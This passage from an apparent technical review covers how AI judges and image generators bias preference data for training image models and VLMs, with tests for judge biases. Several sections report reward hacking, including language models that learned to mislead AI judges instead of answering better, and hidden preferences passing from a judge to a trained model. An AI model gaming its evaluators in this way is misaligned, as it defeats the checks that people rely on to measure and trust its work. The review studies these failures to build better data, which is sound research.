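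These results differ from those of Cai and colleagues, who found HPSv2.0 almost neutral between ethnic groups. The two teams used different images and prompts, and a reward model can be biased on one set and nearly neutral on another. The generator in Cai and colleagues' video study also started with White people in 89% of its videos, so even a strong bias could have raised that share only slightly. Abdel Magid and colleagues deliberately started from images of non-White people, which left far more room for change.

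Optimising the noise tests only the step from reward model to image. Fine-tuning a generator on the same reward models might produce smaller effects, since a penalty would keep the generator close to its starting point, or larger effects after long training.

The reward models with the strongest effects in both studies learned from human choices, so the studies show that bias is transmitted but not that it came from an AI judge. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and VQAScore are partial exceptions. VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows what a text describes, and a VLM judge might score images in much the same way. It ranked images of White people above images of Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. Biases can therefore arise without preference labels. But the VQAScore result comes from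 scoring finished images, so it doesn't show that the bias reaches a trained generator.

### Artefacts and changes of style

Reinforcement learning changes a generator's weights. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the small image generator Janus-Pro-1B with several rewards, including HPS, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, and a multimodal language model fine-tuned to check whether the image matches the prompt. They also combined HPS with the detector.

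Training mainly improved scores related to the reward used, while other scores often fell. Training with HPS produced vivid, over-saturated images, even when the detector was added. The other two rewards led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. The HPS result resembles the invented team's problem, but Hong and colleagues did not test HPS on pairs that differed only in saturation, so the extra colour could be a by-product of something else that HPS rewards.

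Models trained with each of the rewards produced images with structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To see why, the team compiled 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with such faults and one without. The table shows how often several scoring models gave the image without faults the higher score.

| Scoring model | Sound image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
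|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS did little better than chance at picking the image without the flaw. The detector and the language model usually gave both images the same score. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA scored the flawed image higher more often than chance would explain. A reward tends to make artefacts more common only if it favours them, whereas HPS mostly fails to detect them.

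The faults in the trained models may therefore have come partly from Janus-Pro itself. Hong and colleagues show examples of faulty images but do not count how many the generator produced before and after training. They did track scores from a detector built to recognise artefacts, and these did not improve meaningfully under any existing reward. When they added this detector to the HPS reward, the trained model's realism score on a separate benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Changing the reward changed the generator's output, which is further evidence of transmission.

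The changes can also affect what an image contains. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it on about 800,000 comparisons from HPDv3, a human preference dataset. The reward model scores the generator's compressed internal representation of an image, which takes much less computing power than scoring the finished image. They then used the reward model to train the same generator.

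Early in training, the reward and a separate PickScore measurement rose together. Later, PickScore levelled off or fell, and the generated images changed in two unwanted ways. Some included people the prompt had not mentioned, and the style drifted towards anime or illustration when the prompt did not ask for realism. The team had noticed that their reward model tended to give higher scores to images with people, which would explain the added people.

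The paper illustrates both habits with examples from step 780 of training but does not report how common they were or establish where they came from. The human choices in HPDv3 might favour people and illustration, or the reward model might have learned these associations when it was still an image generator. Since the generator in training was the same model, the two may have reinforced each other. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with another reward model trained on the same choices from a different starting point.

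### The judge as the source

Claims that fine-tuned models inherit biases from AI judges often rest on reasoning alone. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) states that feedback from an AI judge passes on the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases. This is plausible, but the survey infers it from how the method works and does not measure it.

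Image selection provides some evidence. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares two ways of getting better images. In one, a VLM picks the best of 16 images from an untrained generator. In the other, a generator trained with reinforcement learning produces a single image. Human labellers and VLM judges then checked the results. All three VLM judges wrongly passed far more of the VLM-picked images than of the trained generator's images, so their results showed a smaller gap between the two methods than the human labels did. One of the judges came from a different model family, so the error was not limited to one family.

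Here the VLM introduces bias when it chooses among 16 candidates, because it favours images with mistakes that VLMs tend to miss. Using its picks as the preferred images in a preference dataset would put those mistakes into the training data. The comparison covers only selection, so it does not show how many of them a generator would learn.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the judge used to train language models while keeping the rest of the training setup much the same. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first. The team then trained language models with each judge and used the reference judge to score the results.

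Models trained against the direct judges eventually received almost perfect scores from them, but their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger direct judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Models trained against the reasoning judges kept improving their scores from the reference judge. A judge's agreement with the reference judge did not predict this difference. The largest direct judge had an agreement score of 87.8, compared with 85.9 for the smaller reasoning judge, yet only training against the reasoning judge led to high scores from the reference judge.

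When the team read the high-scoring answers, they found that the models had learned to mislead AI judges instead of giving better answers. The reference judge was therefore a poor substitute for people. The reasoning judges had also been trained on the reference judge's written reasoning, and those trained without it did not produce the same high scores. The smaller judges may therefore have inherited some of the reference judge's weaknesses, which the trained models then exploited. The experiment shows that the choice of judge can change what a model learns, but it does not trace a particular measured bias from a judge to a model.

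Magistrali and colleagues had a neutral model write sequences of numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model that had been told it loved a particular animal. For each prompt, the preferred sequence was the one whose probability rose most when the judge received this instruction. The team then trained the neutral model on these choices with DPO and asked about its favourite animal. When the judge had been told it loved cats, the trained model's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points compared with a control. When the team swapped the winners and losers, it fell by 7.9 points. The effect was weaker for pandas.

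The labelling method makes this an unusually favourable test. It subtracts the judge's ordinary assessment and leaves only the effect of the instruction, whereas a normal judge's bias is mixed with everything else it considers. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, estimated that in their own setup such a subtraction would remove 96% to 99.6% of the judges' total effect. They therefore tested whether a trait could pass through a judge's full scores:

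1. A small language model writes eight lists of invented syllables or numbers for each prompt.
2. A judge with a preference for one animal scores each list by how probable it finds the text.
3. Training makes the higher-scoring lists more probable.
4. A second run starts from the same weights and prompts, but its judge prefers a different animal.
5. After 80 updates, the researchers compare how strongly the two trained models favour each animal.

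Kim and Choi repeated this in 48 combinations of model, animal pair, type of list and way of giving the judge its preference. Two combinations failed a validity check, and in 17 of the remaining 46, the trained model's preference moved reliably towards its judge's. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the transfer disappeared. This is the most direct evidence that a judge can cause bias in a trained model.

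The effects were small. In a typical case, the relative probability of the two animal names differed by about 7% between the trained models, and in several combinations the animal that the model named did not measurably change. The judge was usually a copy of the model being trained, and when Kim and Choi used judges from another model family, they detected no transfer. A VLM judge and an image generator are even less alike, so a hidden preference of this kind may not pass between them. A bias towards saturated colours could still transfer, because saturation is visible in the images that the judge compares.

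### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have trained image generators or VLMs in runs that differ only in the VLM judge, then measured whether a specific bias of the judge reached the trained models. There also appears to be no such study that varies only the generator supplying the images.

Some studies come close to measuring whether generators inherit a judge's biases. Pham and colleagues trained some image generators on human labels alone and others on their mostly AI-labelled mixture, then compared them on overall preference, visual appeal and match to the prompt. On the first two, an AI judge preferred images from the model trained on the corrected mixture to those from the fully human-labelled model about 57% of the time. A generator could do well on such a test and still inherit the labelling judge's biases. A useful first step would be to test these models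 for the systematic errors that Pham and colleagues had already found in their judge.

*DenseDPO* (2025) reports an experiment that flipped 20% or 40% of the labels used to train a video generator. Both levels lowered every quality measure, and training on half as many labels worked better than training on a full set with 40% flipped. Because the flips were random, the experiment shows the effect of noise but not of a consistent bias.

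The invented team could run the missing experiment on judges by labelling its 10,000 pairs twice, once with the original judge and once with a judge that differs only in its preference for saturation. It would then train a copy of the same generator on each set of labels and compare the saturation of the new images. A third run with human labels would show how far each result is from what users want.

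The two sets would differ in only about 100 labels, so comparing a single run on each could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. In Kim and Choi's experiments, movement common to both runs varied by 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect they were looking for, and they needed at least 16 pairs of runs for each of their reliable results. Training an image generator that many times takes a lot of compute, which may be one reason the experiment is missing. An experiment using a judge with a deliberately exaggerated bias would need fewer runs, but researchers would learn less from it about the slight biases of real judges.

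The generator's effect is harder to isolate. In image training, replacing the generator changes every pair and therefore the judge's labels. The VLM pipeline allows a cleaner comparison because a team could replace only the images and keep the questions, answers and labels. The team would train one VLM on photographs and another on generated versions of the same scenes, then test both with questions about new photographs. The generated versions would have to preserve every detail the questions ask about. Otherwise, some labels would become wrong and the VLM would learn from those errors too.

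## Generating the images and checking them for artefacts

Even a judge with no biases can only choose between the images it receives. The generator therefore shapes the data in four ways, whatever the judge does:

- Training never penalises a defect that both images in a pair share.
- Training rewards a defect that is more common among winning images than among losing ones.
- When an image does not show what its prompt describes, the answer or label attached to it can be wrong.
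- The generator's default people, objects and styles narrow the range of things the judge compares.

### Defects in neither, one or both images

Suppose the invented team's generator sometimes gives people waxy skin, and each image in a pair has this defect independently of the other. The table shows how the 10,000 pairs divide when the defect is rare, common or nearly universal.

| Share of images with waxy skin | Neither image | One image | Both images |
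|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,100 | 1,800 | 100 |
| 60% | 1,600 | 4,800 | 3,600 |
| 99% | 1 | 198 | 9,801 |

Only pairs with exactly one waxy image carry information about skin. When 99% of images are waxy, there are just 198 such pairs, so even a judge that always chose natural skin would add little. Real datasets probably have fewer of these pairs than the table shows, because both images in a pair come from the same prompt, and a prompt that causes the defect once is likely to cause it again.

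Now suppose that 60% of images are waxy and the judge ignores skin altogether. It does prefer soft studio lighting, and picks the softly lit image 60% of the time when only one has it. Half of all images have soft lighting. Waxy skin appears in 80% of those and in 40% of the rest. The 4,800 pairs with one waxy image then divide as follows:

1. In 2,400 pairs, only the waxy image has soft lighting, and it wins 1,440 times.
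2. In 400 pairs, only the other image has soft lighting, and the waxy image wins 160 times.
3. In 2,000 pairs, the lighting is the same, and the waxy image wins 1,000 times.

The waxy image wins 2,600 of the 4,800 pairs, or 54%. When the pairs with two waxy images are included, the defect appears in 6,200 winners and 5,800 losers. Under the ideal formula at β = 0.1, training raises the share of softly lit images from 50% to 98%. It also raises the share of waxy images from 60% to 79%, although waxy skin has no effect on the judge's choices. Such a judge is realistic, since HPS was almost as insensitive to structural faults in the test by Hong and colleagues.

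When a VLM learns from two answers about the same image, the image's defects can't favour either answer directly.

### Images that do not match their prompts

If a prompt asks for three cups but the generator draws two, the dataset may still record "three" as the correct answer, and a VLM trained on this example learns to miscount. In generator training, both images may fail to match the prompt, but the judge still has to pick one, and training then treats the one it picks as a good response.

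Such failures are rare for simple prompts. *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) audited 103 public models released between August 2022 and December 2024. Each model generated images of 100 random objects three times. On average, a classifier failed to recognise the requested object in about 3% of the images. The rate was 0.2% for general-purpose models and 8% for models tuned for anime and animation, some of which produced a particular character or style regardless of the prompt.

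Prompts that describe a whole scene fail far more often. *BiVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2024) built a benchmark from photographs, their captions and altered captions, such as one that added balloons above a motorcycle. For each altered caption, a preference-tuned version of SDXL produced four images, and annotators chose the best or rejected all four. They rejected all four for about 28% of the captions. Annotators then removed cases in which the new image suited the original caption at least as well as the photograph did. Together, the two steps removed 61% of the cases.

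Newer generators make mistakes too. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini image models to draw 90 objects, many of them invented, and to alter them in steps, for example by deforming their shape or adding parts. After automated quality control, the researchers checked 100 random items with these more complex edits by hand and judged 18% to be noisy or undesirable. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 27%. Many edits started from the previous edit's output, in sequences of up to 20, so errors could build up in a way they would not in a single generated image.

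### A narrow range of images

A generator can follow every prompt and still fill in the unspecified details the same way each time. Vice and colleagues compared the objects named in each prompt with those in an automatic caption of the image. They describe the average score of 0.55 as a 55% overlap, but their formula subtracts the overlap from one, so the overlap is about 45%. Much of the mismatch may be harmless, since even a simple picture of an apple needs a background that the prompt may not mention. The mismatch matters for preference data when the generator keeps adding the same things, because the judge then never compares images with different details.

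Image generators that followed prompts more closely did not always produce more varied images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had a lower mismatch score than version 1.4 (0.49 compared with 0.56), but the two scored almost the same on how evenly unrequested objects were spread.

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer generators produce better training images. They had each of 13 generators, released between 2022 and 2025, produce 500 images for each of 200 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained a classifier on each generator's images and tested it on real photographs. When the prompt was only the class name, newer generators tended to produce worse training data, even though they scored higher on following prompts. Many of the generators that did worse on this test produced images concentrated in a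 small part of the range that real photographs cover.

The team saw a similar decline in object detection. A detector trained on real photographs reached an average precision of 20.2, compared with 11.9 for one trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (released in 2022) and 3.1 for one trained on images from Qwen-Image (released in 2025).

Detailed prompts based on real photographs widened the range of images and improved accuracy, but did little to improve fine texture. The autoencoder, which compresses images for a diffusion model and turns the model's output back into pixels, causes part of the texture problem. The team passed real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 without generating anything new. A classifier trained on the results scored 70.5% on unaltered photographs, compared with 73.0% for one trained on the originals. The gap was larger when the classifiers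 saw only fine detail, with scores of 37.6% and 51.6% respectively.

These classifiers learned from synthetic images alone. A VLM has already seen many photographs before fine-tuning, so it would probably lose less.

### Two datasets of generated and edited images

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, introduced Image-DPO to make VLMs rely on the image instead of guessing from the question. Each preference pair has one question, one answer and two images:

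1. The VLM looks at a photograph and suggests an edit or a new image.
2. SDXL generates the new image, or an editing model alters the photograph.
3. The same VLM writes questions and answers about the result and assesses the answers.
4. The pipeline makes a corrupted version by blurring the image, pixelating it or changing one object.

Both examples in a pair use the same question and answer, with the intact image in the preferred example and the corrupted image in the rejected one. For object changes, the team kept only images in which the altered region covered more than 10% of the picture.

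The team trained the VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B on 800,000 such pairs. Its accuracy on a benchmark of images that contradict common expectations rose from 29.7% to 34.2%. As a control, the team added the same corruptions to ordinary pairs of good and bad answers. Accuracy then reached only 31%, so training on corrupted images doesn't explain the whole gain.

The 10% filter measures how large a change is, but not whether it affects the answer. Replacing a sofa can alter a third of the picture while an answer about the window still holds, and training then penalises a correct answer. The VLM also assessed its own answers, so the process does little to catch errors that the VLM tends to miss.

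*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from real photographs and removes objects that VLMs are likely to mention because of the scene, such as the sink in a bathroom. GroundingDINO, which detects objects named in text, locates the sink, and the pipeline masks it. These steps repeat until the detector finds no more sinks. The VLM then describes the masked image ten times, and the image stays in the dataset only if at least five descriptions still mention a sink.

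Both answers in a pair describe the same masked image and begin with the same text, but their next sentences differ. The preferred sentence is accurate according to the detector, and the rejected one mentions at least one object that the detector can't find.

After training on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned absent objects in 4.0% of its responses on a standard benchmark, down from 52.7%. With one round of masking instead of repeated rounds, the figure was 9.2%. Yang and colleagues explain that one round can leave part of an object visible, which makes the labels unreliable.

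Both answers share one image, so traces of the masking cannot indicate which answer was preferred. The method's weakness is that it uses a single detector both to choose what to mask and to determine which sentences are true. If the detector misses a second sink, that sink stays in the image and a correct description of it becomes the rejected answer.

### The real-versus-generated shortcut

Some datasets always put a real or clean image on the preferred side and a generated or damaged one on the rejected side. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), for instance, describes pairs in which a reference image can be preferred to a generated one. If every pair follows this pattern, a model can reduce its loss by recognising an image's source and ignoring its content. A reward model that learned only this would be useless for ranking two generated images. A VLM could learn to make any answer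 less probable when the image looks generated.

Generated images can be very easy to distinguish from real ones. Miranda and colleagues trained simple classifiers on CLIP image features that did this with 100% accuracy on their benchmark.

In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of making the two images more alike. For one version of their VLM dataset, they generated the second image from scratch with a text-to-image model, and for the other they used an editing model to change one detail of the original photograph. The edited images had an average CLIP similarity to the originals of 94.7, compared with 72.9 for the generated ones.

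During training, the VLM ranked the edited pairs correctly less often, as expected if it could no longer use style to identify the right answer. Switching to edited images still raised the average benchmark score by 0.08 to 1.23 points for five existing training methods and two VLMs. These gains are small, and some may come from the answers, which the team also rewrote for the edited images.

More similar images also reduce a mathematical error. The normalising term Z depends on the image, so it doesn't cancel when the two sides of a pair have different images. Training that ignored this difference scored 1.97 points below ordinary DPO with generated images and 0.56 points below it with edited ones.

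Other results suggest that the source of the images is only part of the problem:

- *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) found that generated images worked better as the contrasting side than black or cropped ones.
- *MCM-DPO* (2025) found that rejected images generally worked better the more they resembled the preferred ones, but that performance dropped when the two became too similar.
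- *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) trained an image generator on 288 pairs of real and generated images, then separately on 153 pairs of its own images. Neither run improved how well its images matched their prompts. These datasets are too small to show whether the first run had learned the shortcut.

Yang and colleagues also tried using the original photograph as the preferred image and the masked version as the rejected one, with the same answer for both. When they added these pairs to an existing dataset, the share of responses that mentioned absent objects fell from 5.5% to 1.5%, but accuracy on the general question-answering test VQAv2 dropped from 78.4% to 77.0%. They attribute the drop to penalising whole answers that were still partly true of the masked image. The masks may also have contributed, since they appeared only in the rejected images.

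One remedy, used by Deng and colleagues, is to pair the photograph with an answer that fits it and the edited image with an answer that fits the edit, then train the VLM to prefer each correct combination. Whether an image was generated then no longer predicts the label by itself, but a shortcut remains if the answers also show signs of their source. Miranda and colleagues tested this by matching captions to images using only guesses about which were synthetic. This method chose the right caption for both images in 67% to 75% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Deng and colleagues reduce this risk by changing as few words as possible when they rewrite an answer.

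### Mixing generators and matching the pairs

The invented team can begin by using several generators, because faults vary between them. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) compared generators for a visual benchmark and found that Grok-4 and Flux more often produced unrealistic images or malformed objects.

Mixing generators also helps when most of one generator's images share a defect. If one generator produces waxy skin 99% of the time and another 10%, and every pair contains one image from each, 8,920 of the 10,000 pairs have exactly one waxy image, compared with 198 when both images come from the first generator.

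But in those 8,920 pairs, waxy skin almost always appears with the first generator's other distinguishing features, including its colours and composition. A judge that prefers those colours will also reward the waxy skin. The team therefore needs pairs from one generator, which hold style roughly constant, as well as pairs from two generators, which expose defects that one of them nearly always produces. Neither kind helps with a defect common to all the generators. For example, in tests by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux all reduced accuracy on fine detail by about 14 points.

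The two images in each pair should match in content, processing and file format, apart from the difference being compared. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for detecting generated images, matches content by deriving every prompt from a specific real image. Otherwise, a model could tell real images from generated ones by their subject.

To control for the effects of processing, the team can borrow a method from *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which removes objects from photographs to test VLMs' explanations. The paper also passed images through the same editor with an instruction to preserve the content, so that both versions carried traces of editing. Removing an object changed the VLMs' answers more than this neutral pass did. The match is still imperfect, because only a real edit has to fill a gap. The neutral pass also degrades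 the photographs.

File format can be an easily overlooked clue to whether an image is real or generated. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) tested detectors of generated images after breaking the link between an image's format and whether it was real. One detector, NPR, averaged 48.6% across 16 combinations of formats, where guessing would score 50%. On the worst combination it scored 13.2%, usually rating real images as more likely to be fake than generated ones. Saving every image in the same format and at the same compression level removes this clue, but not the traces of any earlier compression.

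A dataset can also include pairs in which both images are edited and pairs in which neither is. *Can We Model the Artifacts Explicitly?* (2026) uses such pairs to stop a forensic model from relying on general signs of manipulation. In preference data, such pairs would force the model to compare content in at least part of the dataset.

### Verifying what the images show

Automated filters can process very large datasets. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025) used a VLM to check whether each edit followed its instruction and whether the images were clear, and discarded about a million samples. If the same VLM later acts as the judge, it will miss the faults it missed during filtering.

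A separate detector is safer, and strict checks reject many images. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, a 2026 paper on removing shortcuts from classifiers, the best of three editing methods produced a usable edit 38.8% of the time. A usable edit had to pass a VLM check, show the intended change according to detectors and leave the main object intact.

The filters in *Counterfactual Tests* were similarly strict. They rejected an edit if it changed more than 20% of the pixels or less than half of the changed area matched the object meant to disappear. Only 35.5% of candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from another passed. Even after filtering, only 88% of 141 manually checked examples had a correct edit and description.

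Hong and colleagues found that detectors, which check for objects, can miss faults in how those objects are drawn. Filters can also narrow the dataset by rejecting crowded scenes or unusual objects more often than simple ones, so the team should compare rejection rates across types of prompt.

People can catch many of these faults, but they don't always agree on what is acceptable. In the study by Miranda and colleagues, pairs of annotators decided whether any of four images suited a caption. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The team should have at least two people check a random sample of the images that pass the automated filters, and report the error rate with its margin of error.

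### Predicting the labels without the content

Once the judge has labelled a trial batch, the team can test whether a simple classifier predicts the winner from image statistics alone. The classifier would receive only the differences between the two images in properties such as saturation, brightness, sharpness, noise and file size, without the prompt. The team would test it on image pairs from prompts that were not in its training data. Miranda and colleagues ran a similar test, but their classifiers predicted whether an image was synthetic rather than which image won.

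An accuracy well above 50% is a reason to investigate but does not prove a fault, since blurred images are often worse. Running the same test on human labels shows how much of the pattern reflects real preferences. If the classifier identifies the winner almost every time, the dataset probably has a shortcut like the real-versus-generated one.

Low accuracy doesn't prove the data is safe either. In the running example, always guessing the more saturated image would match the judge in 1,100 of the 2,000 evenly matched pairs. If saturation made no difference in the other 8,000, it would match in 4,000 of those, and overall accuracy would be 51%. With 10,000 pairs, chance moves the result by about half a point either way, so the bias would be barely visible. With a test set of 2,000 pairs, chance moves it by about 1.1 points and could easily hide the bias. The classifier can also miss any pattern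 that its chosen statistics don't capture, so the team should repeat the test with features from a pretrained image model such as CLIP.

### Recording where each image came from

The benchmark in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) labels every image as procedural, regenerated, generated or edited. A preference dataset needs more detail:

- the generator and its version
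- the prompt, random seed and settings
- every edit, conversion and change of format
- the result of each filter, including for rejected images

These records let the team trace a defect that turns up later, though they can't reveal one that nobody has looked for. For example, if waxy skin turns out to come from a single generator, the team can retrain without that generator's images. For a commercial generator, the team should also save the original files and the date, because the provider may change the model without changing its name.

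## Testing the judge before it labels the data

Good images can still receive biased labels, so the judge needs tests of its own before it labels thousands of pairs. Each test in the table changes something that either should or should not affect the judge's choice.

| Error | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by position | Show the same pair in both orders | The judge names the same position both times |
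| Rewarding irrelevant appearance | Pair an image with a copy that differs in one feature | One version wins more often than people choose it |
| Answering from expectation | Show a familiar object with an unusual detail | The judge gives the usual answer |
| Preferring the more informative answer | Ask the judge the question directly, then have it compare two answers | It answers correctly but picks a wrong answer |
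| Ignoring the image | Substitute a blank or unrelated image | The choices barely change |
| Missing one kind of mistake | Insert that mistake into a good output | The flawed version ties or wins |

### Swapping the order

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLM judges on generated graphic designs, such as posters and logos. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, had compared the work of four image generators on nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony. Each judge saw every pair of designs twice, in reverse order the second time.

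The position-bias rate is the share of pairs for which a judge picks the same position before and after the two images are swapped. A judge that picks the first position both times has chosen two different images. The rate ranged from 0.44 for Gemma-3-27B to 0.87 for Kimi-VL-A3B.

A judge that always followed the content would score 0, and one that always named the same position would score 1. Random guessing would give 0.5, so a rate of 0.44 could come from arbitrary choices or from a tendency to favour one position. Counting how often the judge names each position helps to tell these apart. The rate also depends on the question. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it was 0.90 on colour harmony but 0.53 on one of the two measures of overall preference.

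When a judge picked the same image in both orders, it agreed with the majority of designers 55% to 66% of the time. Kimi-VL had the highest agreement, at 66%, but it chose consistently on only 13% of pairs. When inconsistent choices were counted as half right, all six judges scored between 51% and 54%. The position-bias rate fell from 0.78 in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to 0.46 in the 32-billion-parameter version, but overall agreement hardly changed.

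The effect of position bias on training depends on how the pipeline orders the images. If the order is random, the bias acts as noise and weakens the signal. If one generator's images always come first, a preference for the first position becomes a preference for that generator, including its colours and defects.

In *Judging to Improve*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) wanted to fine-tune TRELLIS, which turns a single photograph into a 3D object, to produce better furniture. Their judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared two versions of each piece, and they kept a label only if the judge made the same choice when the two versions were swapped. When both versions were independent samples from TRELLIS, the choice flipped in 15 of 16 pairs, leaving one usable label. In the team's earlier study, which compared two different generators, about 26% of choices flipped.

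The paper concludes that the flip rate tracks the real difference in quality. This is plausible, but with 16 pairs the true rate could be as low as about 70%, and the two studies differed in other ways. The paper also describes a rate near 1 as random, although random answers would flip only about half the time. A rate of 94% suggests that the judge chose by position when it could not tell the objects apart. It also chose by position on every pair when the team showed it seven images at once, which is why they switched to two.

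To obtain usable labels, the team paired normal 25-step samples with poor 2-step ones, so that the two differed clearly in quality. The judge preferred the 25-step sample 89% of the time. But artefacts of 2-step sampling then usually appear in the rejected sample, so a model trained on these pairs could learn the same kind of shortcut as one trained on real images paired with generated ones.

### Changing one feature at a time

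A counterfactual pair tests whether a particular feature affects the judge's choice. The hypothetical team can copy an image, raise the copy's saturation by the typical difference between images in its real pairs, and ask the judge to choose. Over many such pairs, shown in both orders, a judge whose choices don't depend on saturation should pick each version half the time.

In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to build FRAME, a benchmark containing 500 generated images of people, animals, illustrations, and indoor and outdoor scenes. Eight VLM judges scored how well each image matched its prompt, then scored altered copies. The table shows how the average score for images of people changed for five of the judges. In the table, "contrast" means gamma correction, which mainly changes the mid-tones, and "visible text" means the words of the prompt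 appearing in the image.

| Judge | Brighter | Contrast changed | Faces smoothed | Visible text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +4.2% | +2.7% | −0.6% | +7.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +3.9% | +2.9% | +2.9% | +4.5% |
| GPT-4o | −2.2% | +3.5% | −8.3% | +14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +4.9% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +12.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +15.8% | +9.8% | +3.8% | +39.1% |

Visible text raised the average score for all five judges in every type of image. Brightness raised it in 22 of the 25 combinations of judge and image type, and the contrast change raised it in 23. Face smoothing raised the score for four of the eight judges and lowered it for the other four. Many of these effects are small in absolute terms. GPT-4.1's 4.2% increase, for example, was a rise from 1.65 to 1.72. The fact that many judges' scores moved in the same direction is more persuasive than any one of these figures.

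Changing the instructions did little to reduce the bias. Brightness raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by 5.9% under the standard prompt, 6.2% when the team told it to disregard superficial changes, and 5.7% when they asked it to reason step by step. The team also had the judge compare pairs of images, running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results, but this did not remove the bias towards appearance, and the altered images still won more often.

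In FRAME, the judge scores only whether an image matches its prompt, so extra brightness should not raise the score. Preference labels often record which image is better overall, and users may prefer brighter images. In that case, the judge's choice is an error only if it differs from the users' choice, so people need to compare at least some of the same counterfactual pairs.

FRAME also does not test saturation. A newer benchmark, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), comes closer because it includes changes to colour and colour temperature that preserve an image's meaning. The hypothetical team should test reduced saturation as well as increased saturation. If the judge prefers the original to both altered versions, it may be penalising signs of editing, so the result is weak evidence about whether it prefers strong colours in general.

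### Checking that the judge uses the image

A VLM can also answer from prior knowledge of a subject instead of from the picture. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with pictures such as a five-legged dog and an Adidas logo with four stripes. Five VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of the time they gave the answer that was correct for the unaltered subject.

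The background contributed to these errors. Removing it raised accuracy to 38% and lowered the share of usual answers to 35%. On the leg-counting task, a simple classifier using the models' internal image features was right 95% of the time, so the models had encoded the extra leg but seldom used that information in their answers. Asking them to check their work helped only slightly.

These models answered questions rather than acting as judges, but the same error could affect preference labels. If a prompt asks for a five-legged dog, a judge that reports four legs whatever the image shows can't reward the generator that followed the instruction. The five models date from 2025, though the paper found similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok-4. A team should repeat the test on its own judge, using unusual details from its own prompts.

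A model can make errors when comparing answers that it does not make when answering directly. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes an informativeness bias, in which a judge favours the answer with more information even when the image does not support it. In one example, the VLM correctly replied that the image did not reveal a name when asked directly, but as a judge it preferred an answer that gave one. In the VLM pipeline, this bias could reward answers that state invented details with confidence.

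Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) tested in *MJ1* whether a judge depended on its images by giving an untrained VLM the correct images, images from other examples, or a blank grey square. Accuracy fell towards chance in both altered conditions, as it should when a judge needs the image. The judge's choices were also least consistent across a swap in answer order when the images came from other examples, because its accurate observations of those images contradicted the answers. A judge whose accuracy does not fall in this test is probably relying on the length or style of the text.

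The last test in the opening table inserts known mistakes. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) does this for both image generation and written answers. Its changes to written answers include naming the wrong object, giving an object the wrong attribute and swapping spatial relations. Because the team knows what it changed, it can tell which kinds of mistake a judge misses. For example, a judge might notice a wrong colour almost every time but miss an object on the wrong side of a table.

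### How well judges agree with people

*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of image judges, tested them on prompt match, safety, image quality and demographic bias. GPT-4o performed best on average. One open model, InternVL, chose the correct image 75.8% of the time when that image was shown first, but 34.8% when it was shown second. The team also fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from six judges and asked people to rank the results. This resembles the missing experiment on judges, but it did not trace a particular bias from a judge to a generator. The benchmark's bias scores also predicted the ranking poorly. GPT-4-vision did best of the six judges on two of the three measures of equal treatment, yet the generator fine-tuned on its feedback ranked fourth for bias.

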